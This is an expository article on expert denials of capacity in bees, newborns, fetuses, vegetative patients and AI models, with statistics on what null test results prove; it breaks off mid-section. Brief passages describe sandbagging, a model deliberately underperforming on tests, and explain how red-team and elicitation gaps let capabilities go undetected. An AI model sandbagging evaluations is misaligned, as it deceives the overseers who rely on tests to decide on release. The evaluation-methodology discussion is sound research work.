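# Expert denials of capacity in patients, animals and AI, and their track record

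## What it means to say that something cannot do a thing

An expert denial of capacity is a specialist's statement that a person, animal or machine cannot do, feel or understand something. In an early example, the zoologist Karl von Frisch (1973) recalled in *Decoding the Language of the Bee* that many biologists in the early 1910s thought bees and other insects were totally colour-blind. The physiologist Carl von Heß supported this view with experiments in which fish, bees and other animals moved towards whichever of several lights looked brightest to them. He found that the relative brightness of colours was almost exactly the same for these animals as for a totally colour-blind person.

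Von Frisch used a different test. He trained bees to come to a coloured card by feeding them sugar syrup on it, then removed the syrup and placed the card among grey ones, at first in 30 shades. A bee that saw only brightness would confuse the coloured card with whichever grey matched its brightness, as Hempel de Ibarra, Vorobyev and Menzel (2014) explain in *Mechanisms, functions and ecology of colour vision in the honeybee*. The bees picked out the coloured card. Physiologists later recorded from single cells in the bee's eye and found three types of light receptor, with peaks in the ultraviolet, blue and green. Heß's mistake was less in his measurements than in what he inferred from them. In 1919 von Frisch objected that Heß had found one sign of human colour blindness, the ranking of brightness, and had treated it as the whole condition.

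People act on denials like this one. Surgeons operated on newborns with little or no pain relief, partly because doctors doubted that newborns could feel pain. AI companies now use inability arguments to defend releasing some models, claiming that a model is safe because it could not cause a given harm even if it tried. Many denials are correct, though, and people have also done damage by wrongly claiming to have found a hidden ability.

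### Capacity, performance and inclination

A capacity is what an entity can do, feel or understand under some achievable conditions, while performance is what it actually does in a given test. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965, using the terms competence and performance. The two can differ in either direction. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give the examples of a student who passes by cheating, without having the knowledge, and a student who has the knowledge but fails out of anxiety. Failures of the second kind can have mundane causes. A student who cannot solve a problem in her head may solve it with pen and paper. In the mirror test, experimenters mark an animal's body and watch whether it tries to remove the mark when it sees its reflection, but an animal might recognise itself and not care about the mark.

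What something can do "under some achievable conditions" depends on which conditions are allowed. It seems fair to allow a person pen and paper, but not five years of lessons. Nearly anyone could learn Finnish in that time, but it would be odd to say that all these people can speak it now. There is no sharp line between the two, so a useful claim about a capacity specifies which aids, how much training and how many attempts are allowed. When the concern is harm, the relevant conditions are those that somebody could actually bring about. If a person who wants to misuse an AI model can train it further, what the model can do after that training counts.

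Ability is also distinct from inclination. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) examines the view that to have an ability is to be disposed to do the thing when trying to, or when otherwise properly motivated. One problem with this view is that a person under deep anaesthesia might raise her arm if she tried, but she cannot try. Still, the view separates two questions that a test result does not: whether the entity tried, and whether it succeeds when it tries. AI researchers call inclination "propensity". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do.

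A chimpanzee may ignore a puzzle because it has just eaten, and a model may refuse to write malicious code because its developers trained it to refuse. Both fail the test, but their failures are weak evidence that they lack the capacity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing a system can complete a task is also little evidence of when it will attempt it. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, is the hardest case for testers because unwillingness then looks exactly like incapacity.

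### Three kinds of denial

In the simplest kind of denial, experts conclude that a capacity is missing because a subject failed a test, as when a patient does not respond or a model does not solve a puzzle. The conclusion depends on whether the test would have detected the capacity if it were there.

Other denials concern a whole kind of entity. Dyer, Garcia and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing in colour*, write that a hundred years ago people often assumed that perceiving colour required a human brain. On that assumption, there was hardly any reason to test bees. A denial about a kind rests on a theory of what the capacity requires, and is only as good as that theory. Some of these theories are very good. For example, an eye with a single type of light receptor cannot separate colour from brightness. But a single member of the kind that clearly has the capacity refutes the denial, however many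 others have failed.

Other denials claim that no system anyone builds will ever have the capacity. Experimenters cannot test machines that do not exist, so such a denial must rest on a proof or a law of nature, not only on the failures of present machines. Alan Turing gave a proof of this kind in 1936, when he showed that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop.

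A report of one failure can easily grow into a broader claim. "This model failed the puzzle" becomes "language models cannot reason", and then "no system of this sort ever will", with no new evidence. Denials about AI models can also go out of date faster than denials about animals. Honeybees have the same eyes they had in 1914, but a denial about one AI model may not hold for the model that replaces it a few months later.

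### What a failed test is worth

Saying that something has a capacity means that it succeeds under at least one set of achievable conditions. One success can therefore establish the capacity, provided that nothing else explains that success. In von Frisch's experiment, the grey cards ruled out brightness, and the absence of syrup ruled out the smell of food. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that success on a single test does not establish a capacity. This is true when the test lacks such controls, because a correct answer could be a lucky guess, or may have been in the model's training data.

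Saying that something lacks a capacity means that it would fail under every achievable condition, but a test covers only a few of those conditions. A null result, in which the capacity does not appear, is therefore evidence against the capacity only to the extent that the test would have detected it if it existed.

How far that is can be worked out. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that the entity has the capacity. Let $s$ be the test's sensitivity, the share of entities with the capacity that it detects, and let $c$ be its specificity, the share of entities without the capacity that fail it, as they should. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability on new evidence, gives the probability of the capacity after a failure:

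$$P(\text{capacity} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{(1-s)\,p}{(1-s)\,p + c\,(1-p)}$$

The numerator is the share of entities that have the capacity but fail anyway (the false negatives), and the denominator is the share that fail for any reason.

Suppose 1,000 patients take a test and 300 of them have the capacity, so that $p = 0.30$. With a specificity of $c = 0.95$, 665 of the other 700 fail. If the sensitivity is only 0.40, 180 of the 300 able patients also fail, so the probability that a patient has the capacity falls from 30% before the test to about 21% after a failure. If the sensitivity is 0.95, a failure looks the same on the patient's chart, but only 15 able patients fail and the probability after a failure is about 2%.

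A success can be much stronger evidence than a failure if patients without the capacity rarely pass. Among the same patients, 120 who have the capacity pass the insensitive test, as do 35 who lack it, so a pass raises the probability that a patient has the capacity to about 77%. If the experimenters tighten the controls until only one in a thousand patients without the capacity passes, a pass raises that probability above 99%, even though the test still misses most of the patients who have the capacity.

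Repeating a test helps less than one might hope because the failures are often not independent. If they were, five failures on the 40% test would lower the probability to about 4%. Each test relies on a response channel, the means by which an entity can show what it can do, such as speech, a hand movement or typed text. A patient who understands every word but cannot move will fail a request to squeeze the doctor's hand every time, so the later failures add no evidence about whether the patient understands.

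Failing an insensitive test is not evidence *for* a hidden capacity. If $p$ was 1%, a failure on the 40% test lowers it to about 0.6%, and a sceptic may reasonably remain a sceptic. Gaps in an evaluation create uncertainty, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also says, but they do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists. In terms of the formula, two experts who look at the same failure may differ over $p$, which is a judgement about the entity, or over $s$, which testers can measure if they can find subjects whose capacity is already known.

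Researchers often skip this step. Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, collected 283 articles whose negative claims rested on statistically non-significant results. Of these, 44 made such a claim in the title, and 37 of those titles (84%) presented the result as the absence of an effect. According to one title, marmosets evaluate how people treat one another and Japanese macaques do not. Some of this is probably loose wording by researchers who knew better. But the statistical results were spread as one would expect if many of the studies were too weak to detect the effects being tested.

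### No success in n trials

Often nobody knows the test's sensitivity, and the tester has only a count of attempts without a success. Surgeons face the same problem when a new operation has not yet caused a serious complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded those who reported complication rates of zero about the rule of three. If an event has not happened in $n$ independent trials, and $n$ is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about $3/n$.

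If the event has probability $q$ on each trial, the chance of $n$ trials without it is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $q$ gives the upper limit, $q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. This is roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 100 trials the exact limit is 2.95%.

A model that fails all 100 attempts at a task may still have a success rate of up to about 3%. If the true rate is 1%, 100 straight failures will happen more than a third of the time, but a user who makes 500 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once.

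The rule covers only the conditions tested. A hundred smooth operations on healthy patients put no limit on the risk to frail ones, and a hundred attempts with one wording of a question put no limit on what another wording would bring out. The rule also assumes that the tester would have noticed the event, which is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who find a count of zero to ask how thoroughly the events were looked for. More elaborate statistics are still limited to the conditions tested. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a limit on the chance of kinds of failure that testers have not yet seen, but it requires test cases drawn from the population the system will face. In the paper's simulation that population was a known set of 4,961 sessions, whereas nobody has such a list for the future users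 of a new model.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output from a model. Kaur defends null results against people who think them worthless, arguing that the absence of harmful output is informative when such output would be common. If a model produces it either once in 100 requests or half as often, 458 requests with no harmful output shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. If both possible rates are ten times lower, a clean result on the 520 requests in the public test set AdvBench multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77, which is very weak evidence.

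Kaur also points out that the rate depends on the testers' methods as well as on the model. Suppose a team's methods would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If that team fails once, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. A fixed list of requests, at the rarer rate, would need about 4,400 clean answers to have the same effect. Making a test more discriminating seems much more efficient than making it longer.

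### Getting an AI model to show what it can do

A language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Developers first train it on enormous quantities of writing, which is called pre-training. They may then fine-tune it by training it further on a chosen task. The text a user gives the model is called a prompt. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a prompt with a rhyming riddle about what is dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. One system immediately answered that it was a sugar cube. Another first wrote out its intermediate reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, and answered that it was a coffee bean.

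Developers can also put a scaffold around a model, which is software that gives it a memory, tools such as a web browser, and several steps in which to work. A model that plans and acts in this way is called an AI agent. Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance, whether by prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training.

The effect of these choices can be large even when the model stays the same. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few steps of internal computation and "glow sticks" after more. They also report a grammar experiment by Hu and Frank. When asked which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", models often did worse than when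 the experimenters compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences. To answer the question, a model needed the skill under study and also the ability to give a verdict on grammar.

A model may fail at a task because of the form in which it receives the input. Language models became notorious for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that a model may receive the word as three fragments, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to single letters, so the failure resembles a limit of perception more than a failure to think. According to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a single wrong answer may also come from unstable output, an ambiguous question or a fault in the software that reads the answers.

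This matters most in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, because a false negative may lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a statement about a model's capabilities that does not say how they were elicited is a statement about a testing configuration. On this view, "the model cannot do this" means something like "the model did not do this in one attempt, without tools or fine-tuning."

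## Newborn babies and pain

Newborn babies cry, grimace and pull away when someone pricks them with a needle. Experts who denied that newborns feel pain took these reactions for reflexes, which can happen without feeling. A nursing handbook chapter, *History and Overview of Neonatal Pain*, traces the idea to Charles Darwin, who held in 1872 that babies' reactions to pain were only reflexive. The anatomist Paul Flechsig seemed to supply a physical reason. He thought that parts of a newborn's nervous system could not function because they still lacked myelin, the fatty coating that speeds up signals in many nerve fibres.

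In *Infant Pain Denial*, Fernández-Fontecha (2025) traces the denial of infant pain from 1890 to 1950 in the child study movement, behavioural psychology and paediatrics. She argues that these disciplines' struggle with one another for recognition partly shaped accounts of children's pain.

### Pinpricks, myelin and memory

Psychologists tested whether newborns feel pain by pricking them with pins. *Babies Don't Feel Pain* (Chamberlain, 1999) describes many of these experiments. Chamberlain campaigned against the denial of infant pain, but the details are useful. In 1917 Mary Blanton reported from Johns Hopkins University that half of a group of sleeping newborns moved the hand and forearm when pricked on the wrist. When someone drew blood from a baby's big toe, the baby immediately raised the other foot and pushed with it. In 1925 the psychologists Mandel and Irene Sherman found that babies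 reacted to weaker stimulation as they grew from one day old to twelve, which suggested that they were rather insensitive at birth. The Shermans did not mention that all the mothers had received anaesthetic drugs during labour, which may well have dulled the babies too.

Myrtle McGraw published the most influential of these studies in 1941. She had pricked 75 children with a blunt safety pin at intervals from birth to age four, giving ten pricks each to the head, trunk, arms and legs, and made some 2,000 observations. A few babies who were hours or days old did not respond. The usual response was crying and a diffuse movement of the whole body. McGraw concluded that sensitivity was weak for the first week to ten days, and that a newborn's cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain, was too immature for the baby to tell where the pain came from.

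Neither conclusion follows. McGraw also overlooked the mothers' anaesthetics, which may have drugged the babies who did not respond. And a baby who knows exactly where the pin is may still thrash about, because newborns have little control over their limbs. The anaesthesiologist Tyler likewise wrote in *Pain in the Neonate* (1988) that newborns' limited movements may reflect limited motor ability rather than limited perception. In 1974 other researchers pricked 124 full-term newborns around the knee. Within six pricks, every baby had moved its arms and legs, usually with a grimace or a cry, which the researchers called the complete response.

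The argument from myelin failed because adults' pain signals also travel along fibres with little or no myelin, as Anand and Hickey pointed out in *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus* (1988). Missing myelin slows a signal down, but the signal has less distance to travel in a baby, which makes up for the delay.

Some doctors argued instead that a baby who remembers no earlier pain cannot interpret a new one as an adult would. Others thought that a pain the baby would forget did not matter much. That is an ethical view and doesn't show that newborns can't feel pain, since a baby could feel a pain and later forget it. Anand and Hickey also cited evidence that newborns retain something of a painful experience. In one randomised trial, 90% of circumcised babies showed altered behaviour for more than 22 hours after the procedure, compared with 16% of uncircumcised babies. A similar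 trial found no such changes in babies given a local anaesthetic.

### Surgery under paralysis

During surgery, anaesthetists suppressed the reactions that the experts were arguing about. A standard method for newborns, the "Liverpool technique", combined oxygen, nitrous oxide (laughing gas) and a muscle relaxant, which stops nerve signals from reaching the muscles. The relaxant keeps the patient still but does not relieve pain. Nitrous oxide relieves pain well, but it cannot produce complete anaesthesia at normal air pressure. Tyler reports that about half of adults who have surgery under this combination later remember conversations or other events from the operation.

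Some teams left out the nitrous oxide as well. Chamberlain quotes a 1982 text saying that a common heart operation on premature babies could be "safely accomplished with oxygen and pancuronium [a muscle relaxant] as the sole agents".

A paralysed baby cannot cry, grimace or pull away. Its heart rate and blood pressure may still rise, but these can change for other reasons during surgery. So a surgeon could operate on hundreds of paralysed babies without seeing a clear sign of pain, even if they were in pain.

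Jeffrey Lawson, a premature baby, had heart surgery in 1985 to tie off his ductus arteriosus, a vessel that lets blood bypass the lungs before birth and sometimes stays open afterwards. Surgeons cut into his neck and chest, opened him from the breastbone round to the backbone and pried his ribs apart. His mother, Jill Lawson, later found out that he had been paralysed and awake. In her account, which Chamberlain retells, the anaesthesiologist said that "it has never been shown that premature babies have pain". She and other parents took their stories to newspapers, radio and television.

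### The 1987 trial

By then Kanwaljeet Anand, a young doctor at Oxford, was measuring how surgery changed newborns' blood chemistry. Muscle relaxants stop a baby from moving but don't block the release of hormones, so he could still measure a response. His 1985 thesis, *Metabolic and endocrine effects of surgery and anaesthesia in the human newborn*, described a preliminary study of 29 babies whose stress response to surgery was larger than an adult's but passed more quickly.

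He then ran randomised trials. The best known, *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green, 1987), studied 16 premature babies who were having the ductus tied. All received nitrous oxide and the muscle relaxant d-tubocurarine. Eight also received fentanyl, a strong opioid, at 10 micrograms per kilogram.

The eight babies without fentanyl had significantly greater changes in:

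- adrenaline and noradrenaline, which prepare the body for an emergency;
- glucagon, which raises blood sugar, and the ratio of insulin to glucagon;
- the steroid hormones aldosterone, corticosterone, 11-deoxycorticosterone and 11-deoxycortisol;
- blood glucose, lactate and pyruvate.

On the second and third days after surgery, the urine of the babies not given fentanyl also contained more 3-methylhistidine relative to creatinine, a sign that the body is breaking down its own protein. These babies had more circulatory and metabolic complications than the fentanyl group. The researchers concluded that preventing the stress response "may be associated with an improved postoperative outcome".

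Eight babies per group is enough to detect a large difference in hormones, but too few to estimate the rate of complications precisely. If a complication occurs in none of eight babies, its true rate could still be as high as 31%, by the exact formula behind the rule of three. The result is stronger because it recurred with other drugs and operations. Anand's thesis also reports a trial of the anaesthetic gas halothane in 36 newborns and one of high-dose fentanyl in 13 newborns having heart surgery. In both, deeper anaesthesia reduced the stress response and left the babies more stable.

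The trial caused an uproar in Britain. Some people alleged that the researchers had experimented on helpless infants, and a parliamentary investigation began. Newspapers wrote of disgraceful doctors who operated on babies without anaesthesia and later printed apologies, according to the summary of Washington University School of Medicine's *Kanwaljeet S. Anand Oral History*. Some doctors already thought the Liverpool technique was inadequate, and they said so in letters to the *Lancet*, which had published the trial. The researchers answered that the technique was well accepted and that they had compared it with an improvement.

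Later in 1987 Anand and the anaesthetist Paul Hickey published their review of about 200 works. They reported that newborn skin has at least as many pain-sensing nerve endings per area as adult skin, and that fibres from the thalamus, the brain's relay station, connect to the cortex between 20 and 24 weeks of gestation. An accompanying editorial, which the Los Angeles Times (1987) quoted, called the idea that newborns are insensitive to pain a "now outmoded notion".

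In their review, Anand and Hickey wrote that none of their data showed whether newborns experience pain subjectively as older children and adults do. They also described the unpublished evidence linking light anaesthesia to deaths after heart surgery as preliminary. People often overstate what the review showed. The nursing handbook, for example, calls it a trial that made clear that even a fetus can experience pain.

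In the same year, the American Academy of Pediatrics said that doctors now had safe ways to anaesthetise newborns, and should decide when to do so by the same guidelines they used for other high-risk patients. Tyler writes that the American concern behind this statement came from information unrelated to Anand's trial, so the parents' campaign probably contributed to it.

Practice changed slowly outside the operating theatre. In a study published in 1997, 239 babies in intensive care underwent 2,134 invasive procedures in one week, and only 0.8% of the babies received pain relief. In a 2003 study, about a third did. The Academy and the American Pain Society had issued a call to action on children's pain in 2001.

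In 2006 two research teams used near-infrared light to measure blood flow in newborns' brains during painful procedures. The flow changed in the primary somatosensory cortex, the area that receives touch and pain signals from the body, in babies with a gestational age as low as 25 weeks. These results contradict the idea that a newborn's pain signals never reach a working cortex.

### How much was denial and how much was caution?

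Surveys suggest that the usual account, in which doctors operated on babies without anaesthetics because they thought babies felt no pain, is too simple. For *Paediatric anaesthetists' perceptions of neonatal and infant pain* (1988), Purcell-Jones, Dorman and Sumner sent a questionnaire to all 66 members of the paediatric anaesthetists' association in the United Kingdom and Ireland, and 60 replied. Most believed that even newborns feel pain but were reluctant to prescribe pain relief. *Neonatal pain perception, management and review of practises among medical workers* (Okonkwo, Okolo and Omoigberale, 2023) puts the share who denied the pain at 7% or 13%, depending on the group of babies. When other researchers repeated the survey about seven years later, nobody denied it.

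The survey's respondents were specialists in anaesthetising children, and their answers were published a year after the trial, so the survey may well understate how common denial had been among doctors in general. Anand and Hickey wrote of a "widespread belief in the medical community" that newborns might be incapable of perceiving pain.

The fear of the drugs had some basis. Halothane depresses heart function more in newborns than in older patients, and opioids can interfere with breathing, especially because a newborn's liver and kidneys clear them slowly. *Analgesic efficacy and safety of morphine* (Hartley, Moultrie and colleagues, 2018) found that morphine by mouth could harm premature babies breathing without a ventilator, and found no evidence that it relieved their pain during an eye examination. But the risks depended on the drug and the setting. In 1981 the anaesthetists Robinson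 and Gregory had already reported safe fentanyl anaesthesia in premature babies having the same operation as Jeffrey Lawson.

*Neonatal pain* (1993) surveyed 352 American specialists in newborn medicine. Almost all said that even the most premature babies perceive pain. Those who thought that newborns feel less pain than adults were more likely to consider the drugs too dangerous and to cite missing myelin. They also reported seeing fewer signs of pain and giving less pain relief after surgery. The survey does not show which belief came first. Fear of a drug gives a doctor a reason to doubt that the baby needs it, but a doctor who already doubts the pain has little reason to accept the drug's risks.

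By the late 1980s, then, probably only a minority of specialists flatly denied that newborns feel pain, but vaguer doubts made it easier to withhold risky drugs. Doctors were also more cautious about giving the drugs than about withholding them, because a death under halothane was visible and hardly anyone had measured the harm of operating without enough anaesthesia. Anand's trials measured that harm, which gave even doctors who were still unsure about pain a reason to change their practice.

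It is unclear how many babies had surgery with no anaesthetic at all. In a letter to the Los Angeles Times, *Search for Relief From Pain* (1991), the assistant director of a Californian newborn unit said the claim that almost all premature babies were treated this way until four or five years earlier was "totally baseless". Some hospitals had by then used anaesthesia on infants for about twenty years. But Anand and Hickey found that giving little or no anaesthesia was widespread, particularly for premature babies.

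Doctors who believe that newborns feel pain do not always treat it either. In the Nigerian survey by Okonkwo and colleagues, 98% of doctors thought that newborns feel pain, but only 32% thought that pricking a baby's heel for blood called for pain relief.

### What stress hormones can show

Physiologists call the nerves' detection of harmful stimuli *nociception*, which can happen without awareness, and reserve the word *pain* for an unpleasant experience. In *If we cannot be sure about fetal pain, what should we do?*, the psychologist Derbyshire (2026) argues that the trials of the 1980s showed that surgery without adequate anaesthesia causes a harmful stress response, but did not show that newborns consciously feel pain. He thinks the benefit to the babies was reason enough to treat them.

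He is right on the narrow point. *Fetal Pain* (Dominsky and Solt, 2026) describes a particularly clean experiment from the 1990s that shows both the strength and the limit of hormonal evidence. Doctors who need to put a needle into a fetus's blood supply can use a vein inside the fetus's liver, where there are nerves, or the place where the umbilical cord joins the placenta, where there are none. Cortisol, noradrenaline and beta-endorphin rose within minutes when the needle went through the fetus's body, but not when it went into the cord. In a later randomised trial, fentanyl given directly to the fetus weakened the response. The hormones were therefore reacting to signals from the nerves, and not just to the general disturbance of the procedure. But a nervous system could produce this whole pattern without the fetus experiencing anything, in which case an opioid would suppress the response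 without relieving any pain.

The lack of a hormonal response would not show a lack of pain either. Anand and Hickey cite a study in which full-term newborns had no rise in cortisol, adrenaline or noradrenaline after a needle was put into a vein, which most adults would say hurts. Nobody can calculate the sensitivity of a hormone test for *felt* pain, because no newborn's feelings are known by other means.

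The case that newborns feel pain combines evidence from their facial expressions and cries, the working nerve pathways to their cortex, and the lasting changes in behaviour that a local anaesthetic prevents. The case is strong, and the old arguments against it have failed, but it is still an inference in a way that von Frisch's proof of colour vision in bees was not.

### The dispute over fetal pain

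Pain is much harder to infer before birth. In 1999 Derbyshire argued that anything worthy of the name pain required about twelve months of development *after* birth. A 2005 review in the medical journal *JAMA* put the earliest possible start of pain at 29 to 30 weeks of gestation, when the pathways from the thalamus to the cortex begin to function. In 2010 Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists added that chemicals in the womb keep the fetus in a continuous sleep-like state.

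Both arguments have weakened. Observers have found that fetuses are awake for roughly 9% to 21% of the time in the last weeks of pregnancy, and the College no longer used sedation as a central argument in its 2022 review. Derbyshire and Bockmann questioned the argument about the cortex in *Reconsidering fetal pain* (2020). They pointed to working connections between the thalamus and the subplate, a temporary layer of neurons beneath the developing cortex, and concluded that neuroscience could not definitively rule out pain before 24 weeks. By 2026 Derbyshire thought that a fetus of about 18 weeks might meet the requirements for a simple, unreflective kind of pain.

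The professional bodies are still sceptical. The College considers pain unlikely before 28 weeks, and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists holds that the fetus lacks the capacity for it until after at least 24 to 25 weeks. Dominsky and Solt reviewed the evidence in October 2026 and found no established age at which pain begins. They accept that pain may not require a mature cortex, but note that nobody has shown that the circuits that develop earlier are enough.

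Doctors who disagree about whether a fetus feels pain can still agree on treatment. The American Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine thinks conscious pain is unlikely at the ages when many fetal procedures take place, but it suggests giving the fetus opioids during invasive surgery to dampen the stress response and make the operation safer. Derbyshire warns that pain relief is not automatically the cautious choice, because the drugs and the extra steps carry risks for the fetus and the pregnant woman. In newborns, researchers could use trials to weigh such risks against a measured benefit, but no trial has yet tested whether pain relief by itself improves the outcome of fetal surgery.

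## Patients diagnosed as vegetative

Severe brain injury can leave a person unable to speak or to move on purpose. These patients may stay unresponsive for years, and doctors have to judge from very little evidence whether they are aware of anything.

Rohaut, Eliseyev and Claassen (2019), in *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients*, give the usual definitions. A patient in a coma has closed eyes and does not wake, even in response to pain. In the vegetative state, which many doctors now call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, the patient's eyes open but nothing in the patient's behaviour indicates awareness of self or surroundings. A patient in a minimally conscious state shows small but definite signs of awareness, which may come and go. Researchers add "minus" to the name if the signs are only of the simplest kind, such as following an object with the eyes, and "plus" if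 the patient also shows some grasp of language, for example by obeying a command. A patient with locked-in syndrome is conscious but paralysed in all four limbs and much of the face.

These definitions describe behaviour, but experts also take the vegetative diagnosis to describe the patient's mind. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) quotes a task force of medical societies that in 1994 called such patients "unaware and insensate" and said that they lacked the cortical capacity to be conscious of pain. Such statements influence decisions about life support. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed doctors to withdraw life-sustaining treatment from Karen Ann Quinlan after a neurologist testified that she had lost her "cognitive sapient" state.

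### What better bedside testing found

American and British studies from the 1990s found that 37% to 43% of patients diagnosed as vegetative showed signs of awareness. In 2002 specialists published criteria for the minimally conscious state, which should have made such mistakes rarer.

Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state*, compared staff diagnoses of 103 patients in Belgian hospitals and rehabilitation centres with the results of a standardised examination. Each patient's doctors, nurses and therapists first tried to agree on a diagnosis from their daily observations. If even one of them disagreed, the researchers recorded the diagnosis as uncertain. A researcher then examined the patient once with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, a fixed series of tests of hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication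 and wakefulness. Patients got credit for following a command only if they did so in three of four trials.

The staff had unanimously judged 44 patients to be vegetative, but 18 of them (41%) scored as at least minimally conscious on the scale. Eight of the 18 fixed their eyes on something or followed it, which is easy to miss without testing for it. Four responded to spoken commands. The staff disagreed about another 18 patients, 16 of whom showed signs of awareness.

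The researchers knew the staff's diagnosis before they examined each patient, which may have made them look harder or score more generously. There is also no independent measure of awareness to check the scale against. But the rule about repeated responses makes generous scoring harder, and the result is close to those of the earlier studies.

The diagnosis also depends on which stimuli the examiner uses and how often the test is repeated. Patients follow a moving mirror with their eyes more readily than a moving person or object, and they turn towards their own name more readily than towards other sounds. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *The misdiagnosis of prolonged disorders of consciousness by a clinical consensus*, used such stimuli and repeated the scale at least five times within a week. Of 89 patients whom Chinese clinicians had diagnosed as vegetative, one examination found 22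 (25%) to be minimally conscious, and the full series found 34 (38%). One more patient had recovered beyond the minimally conscious state.

Repetition helped because the causes of failure, such as drowsiness, changed from day to day. But Wang and colleagues kept each patient's best result, so holding five sessions also increased the risk of mistaking a chance movement for a deliberate one.

Video analysis can detect movements too small for a clinician to see, though it cannot help patients who cannot move at all. In *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients*, researchers filmed the faces of 37 comatose patients while giving them commands. Their software detected eye-opening in 30 of 36 patients, while clinicians saw it in 25, and it detected the movement about four days earlier than clinicians did.

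### Imagining tennis in a scanner

In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues tested whether a patient could respond through her brain activity. She was 23 and had been in a vegetative state for five months, according to Scientific American's *Is Anybody in There?* They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as parts of the brain become more or less active. Her brain responded to ordinary speech just as healthy volunteers' brains did. Since a brain might process speech without awareness, the researchers then gave her instructions to follow.

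*Distributed harmonic patterns of structure-function dependence orchestrate human consciousness* describes the procedure as later researchers used it:

1. The researchers ask the patient to imagine standing on a tennis court and hitting a ball back and forth whenever she hears the word "tennis".
2. They say "tennis", wait 30 seconds, then say "relax" and wait another 30 seconds. They do this five times, which takes five minutes.
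3. They repeat the procedure with the word "navigation", for which the patient imagines walking through the rooms of her home or the streets of a familiar city.
4. They compare brain activity during the imagining with activity during the rests, looking in regions where healthy volunteers show a difference.

Imagining tennis activates the supplementary motor area, which is involved in planning movements. Imagining a walk through the house activates regions involved in navigation. Owen's patient showed both patterns of activity in the same brain regions as the volunteers.

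Two groups of critics objected that the words "tennis" and "house" might have set off this activity automatically. Owen's team replied in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (2007) that additional data ruled this out and that awareness was still the simplest explanation. The design also counts against the objection, because an automatic reaction to a single word would have to last half a minute and then stop at the word "relax", five times in a row.

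A further experiment made the objection much harder to defend. For *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness* (2010), Martin Monti and colleagues scanned 54 patients in Cambridge and Liège, and five could produce the right brain activity on request. *Consensus on covert awareness* (Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of the five were diagnosed as vegetative and three as minimally conscious. One patient also answered yes-or-no questions about his life by imagining tennis for one answer and a walk for the other. The wording of such a question cannot trigger the correct answer, because the patient has to understand the question, remember the fact and choose the matching image.

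These few cases disproved the claim that nobody who meets the behavioural criteria for the vegetative state is aware, but they did not show that the typical vegetative patient is aware. In one patient whose scan had contradicted the vegetative diagnosis, a more thorough bedside examination also found signs of awareness, so better bedside testing could have corrected the diagnosis without a scanner.

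### Following commands in intensive care

Scanners are expensive, and moving a patient to one from intensive care is risky. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, works at the bedside and is easy to repeat. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes a method that Jan Claassen and colleagues published in 2019. The patient repeatedly hears "keep opening and closing your right hand" and later "stop opening and closing your right hand" through headphones. Researchers train a computer program on part of the EEG to tell which command came before a given stretch of recording. If the program does this better than chance on stretches it was not trained on, they conclude that the patient is responding differently to the two commands.

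Claassen and colleagues tested 104 unresponsive patients in intensive care and got a positive result in 16 (15%), typically within days of the injury. A year later, 7 of those 16 (44%) could function without a caregiver for at least eight hours a day, compared with 12 of 84 patients (14%) whose result had been negative. Hawkins describes patients with a positive result as over four times more likely to recover to this degree, but that figure is an odds ratio. They were about three times as likely to do so.

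The link with recovery suggests that the test detects something real about the patient's brain, but it is weaker evidence that the patient was following commands. A less damaged brain might recover better and also produce an EEG that is easier for the program to classify, even if the patient understood nothing said to them in the first week.

### The 2024 study

The largest study so far is *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024). "Cognitive motor dissociation" is their term for responding to commands with brain activity but not with the body, which others call covert awareness. The study included 353 adults whom six centres in Europe and the United States had tested between 2006 and 2023. Each patient was examined with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised and had at least one fMRI or EEG test of command-following within a week of that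 examination.

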